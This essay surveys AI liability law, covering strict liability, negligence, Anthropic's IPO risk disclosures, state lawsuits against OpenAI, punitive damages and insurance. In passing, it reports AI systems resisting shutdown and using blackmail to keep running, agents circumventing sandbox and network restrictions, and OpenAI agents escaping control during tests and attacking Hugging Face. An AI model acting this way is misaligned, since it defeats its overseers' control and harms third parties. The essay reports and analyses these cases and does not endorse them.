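Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour hit by rubble from blasting or bitten by someone's pet tiger. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous, and Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

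American courts often consult the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by judges, academics and practising lawyers. Its second edition lists six factors:

- how high the risk is;
- how serious the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether the place is suitable;
- whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

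The third edition's test is whether the activity is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

The leaders' statements support both sides. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's admission to investors that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", which supports Weil's argument. But Amodei argues that good choices can make the risks very small, and if so, the ordinary duty of care may be enough. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), when it refused to hold a shipper strictly liable for a toxic chemical leak from a railway car near Chicago because careful handling could have prevented it.

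Whether the activity is common depends on how a judge describes it. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes adapting negligence instead. Courts could borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened. If a new toaster bursts into flames, its owner doesn't have to identify the faulty part. Similarly, someone hacked by an AI agent could win without showing which step in its training went wrong, which even the developer may not know. Ramakrishnan would also let people recover damages for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong.

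### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose material risks in a registration statement. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's statement and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

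Investors can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if a registration statement omits a required material fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. A company whose chief executive had publicly given a 25 per cent chance of disaster would have risked a lawsuit if it had left the subject out of its prospectus. Securities law therefore gives Anthropic a reason to publish admissions that an injured person's lawyer could later quote.

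How a company words a risk also matters. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that might happen, when it already had. Anthropic avoided at least part of that problem by disclosing that models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" (a sandbox is a closed test environment). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi still thinks the company played down the danger, because its filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as a routine problem.

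Disclosing a risk gives a company some protection against claims by its investors, but none against claims by anyone else it harms. If Anthropic's AI agents broke into someone's computer, that person would not have agreed to the risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

### The lawsuits so far

Khan says several judges have let cases against AI companies get past the first stage. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The judge also let her argue that Google had knowingly assisted the chatbot's maker, partly because she alleged that Google's staff had warned about the underlying technology. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided how strong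 those warnings were as evidence.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in 2026 and wants Altman held personally liable. According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, he alleges that OpenAI's documents had warned since at least 2023 that its model could coach people in committing crimes, and that Altman overruled safety staff. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that Florida also alleges OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of months to launch it a day before a Google model. If Florida can prove these allegations, it will have much better evidence of recklessness than any forecast of extinction.

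ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards while testing its models, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and later admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests.

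California is suing under a statute against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance, not for negligence. These let it seek penalties and court orders without claiming compensation for a victim. The warnings also help California argue that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that its tests were secure and closely watched when it knew about the danger.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same statute. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman, Amodei and Musk on the danger and comments that the defendants "are not wrong". The groups want a court order, not damages, which makes sense if money can't repair the harm they fear. But private plaintiffs under this statute, unlike the state, must show that they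 lost money or property themselves. Proving that Amodei fears AI doesn't meet this requirement. The groups also list break-ins at an Australian government health database and elsewhere, but other people suffered those losses.

### Making small accidents pay for large risks

Damages can't deter a company from causing human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect them. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. These damages would be for the larger risk the company took, and wouldn't require malice or recklessness.

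Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which no company could pay for. The expected loss is $10 million. Suppose the same weakness also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a lesser accident whose victims can sue. To make the developer account for the larger risk, courts would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for the lesser accident, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $10 billion has an expected cost of $10 million. The developer would then have reason to spend up to $10 million more than ordinary damages justify on fixing the weakness before release.

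This works only if preventing the lesser accident also prevents the catastrophe. If a cheap patch makes the lesser accident one-tenth as likely but leaves the catastrophe just as likely, the developer's expected punishment falls to $1 million even though the public is hardly any safer.

A court would also need to estimate probabilities that nobody can measure. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, damages for the same accident should be $100 billion. Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent doesn't help, because it covers the future of AI in general and not the release of one model. If courts used leaders' estimates to set damages, leaders would soon give lower ones.

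The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the lesser accident did $100 million of harm, a $10 billion award would be 100 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's award would punish a company for harm that hasn't happened to anyone. Congress or a state could try setting the charge by statute, though companies would surely challenge that too.

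Many companies also couldn't pay such an award. According to thezvi, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, so it could survive one. A start-up with $50 million would go bankrupt, and because it can't lose more than it has, its expected punishment is only $50,000. The scheme would therefore deter the start-up much less than Anthropic, even if their models were equally dangerous. Shareholders, too, can lose only what they invested. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that this privilege makes sense only when someone can pay for the harm afterwards, so it calls for licensing and testing before companies like Anthropic sell shares.

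Finally, victims have to prove that a particular model caused their injury. If someone makes a pathogen with help from three companies' chatbots, a downloaded model and some textbooks, each company can argue that he would have succeeded without its product. The chatbot companies hold the records that might show otherwise, and there may be no records for the downloaded model.

Weil's idea is most promising for AI agents that escape their limits. These accidents have happened often enough for courts to learn from them, developers usually have logs, and the weaknesses that allow a small escape may well allow a large one too.

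### When compulsory insurance helps

If developers had to buy insurance, victims could be paid even if the developer was bankrupt. But an insured company may take less care because someone else will pay, a problem called moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover them, or make them pay part of each loss. Trout thinks insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customers, because the market punishes companies too little for those.

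For example, an insurer might charge a careful developer $20 million a year and a careless one $100 million. The careless developer could save $80 million a year by improving, even if it could never have paid a large claim itself. But if the insurer can't tell them apart and charges both $60 million, neither gains anything by being careful.

Trout recommends requiring insurance for catastrophes but not for routine losses. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it covers. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' accidents and want them to be careful, though with only about five members, they might also go easy on one another. He would rule out pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns mainly to insure itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but it did not fund the research.

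Insurers are wary of AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies by mid-2026. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

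The government could cover losses above what insurers will accept, as it did for nuclear reactors, but taxpayers would then bear the risk. Every policy also has a limit. An insurer that can lose at most $20 billion has no more financial reason to prevent human extinction than to prevent a $20 billion accident. Compulsory insurance is therefore poorly suited to extinction risk, though it is a good tool for severe accidents that society would survive.

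### Should obeying the rules protect a company?

Amodei says no. In a passage thezvi quotes, he wants AI companies to be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided by fault. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, confirms that he would keep this liability for companies that obey the new rules. He also thinks liability alone is not enough to ensure safety.

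His position would mostly preserve the present law, since courts already treat obeying a safety statute as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. It also goes much less far than Weil's strict liability, which would make Anthropic pay even when it had been careful.

Some proposals would give developers more protection. California's SB 813 would have given certified developers partial protection from liability. The RISE Act, a federal bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some civil lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI. To qualify, developers would have to publish certain technical documents. The bill would not protect developers who act recklessly.

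Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues for such limits on economic grounds. It says software has driven American growth for two decades while largely escaping tort liability, and that lawsuits could end this. It also lists technologies that received waivers, including Covid vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches. The rocket example is weaker than it sounds because American law makes launch companies carry insurance or show that they can pay for harm to the public, though the government may cover part of any larger loss.

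Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* imagines a man who discovers a spring whose water makes people intelligent and sells the water to everyone else. The newsletter argues that it would be absurd to make him pay for everything people do with their intelligence. This is a good argument for limiting liability when customers misuse a model in ways its developer couldn't reasonably prevent. It doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because there was no customer and OpenAI was running the agents itself.

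### Would leaders stop warning?

If plaintiffs can quote every warning, company lawyers may tell executives to stop giving them. An experiment published in 2000 provides some evidence for this worry. The economist Kip Viscusi asked people eligible for jury service to judge imaginary cases against companies. They tended to punish a company more severely if it had analysed a risk and decided that a precaution was too expensive. A company might conclude that it is safer not to analyse the risk.

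However, a company also takes legal risks by staying silent. Investors can sue over omissions, users can sue over a failure to warn, and courts can make the company hand over internal documents. A jury is also likely to think worse of a company that hid a danger than of one that announced it.

Legislators can make it cheaper for a company to warn about a danger than to stay silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident. After an accident, a company that had warned about the danger would pay $100 million, while one that had said nothing would pay $80 million because victims could prove less. The average cost is then $10 million with a warning and $8 million without one. If the law adds a $70 million penalty for concealment, and investigators detect concealment after half of such accidents, the average cost of silence rises to $11.5 million,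 which is more than the cost of warning.

The worry that companies will stay silent is most serious for incident reports and frank safety assessments, because these are specific enough to win a case and are what governments need most.

Other industries protect this kind of candour. A plaintiff in federal court can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. No one can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a lawsuit for damages. Pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't use the reports to punish them. Openness can also reduce lawsuits. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, although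 claims were also falling elsewhere in the state.

A similar rule for AI could keep a prompt and honest report to a regulator out of damages trials, while letting victims prove the same facts from logs and testimony. A company that reported late or left out something important would lose the protection. Some victims would lose cases they should have won, because the company's report may be the only account of the accident that a jury could understand.
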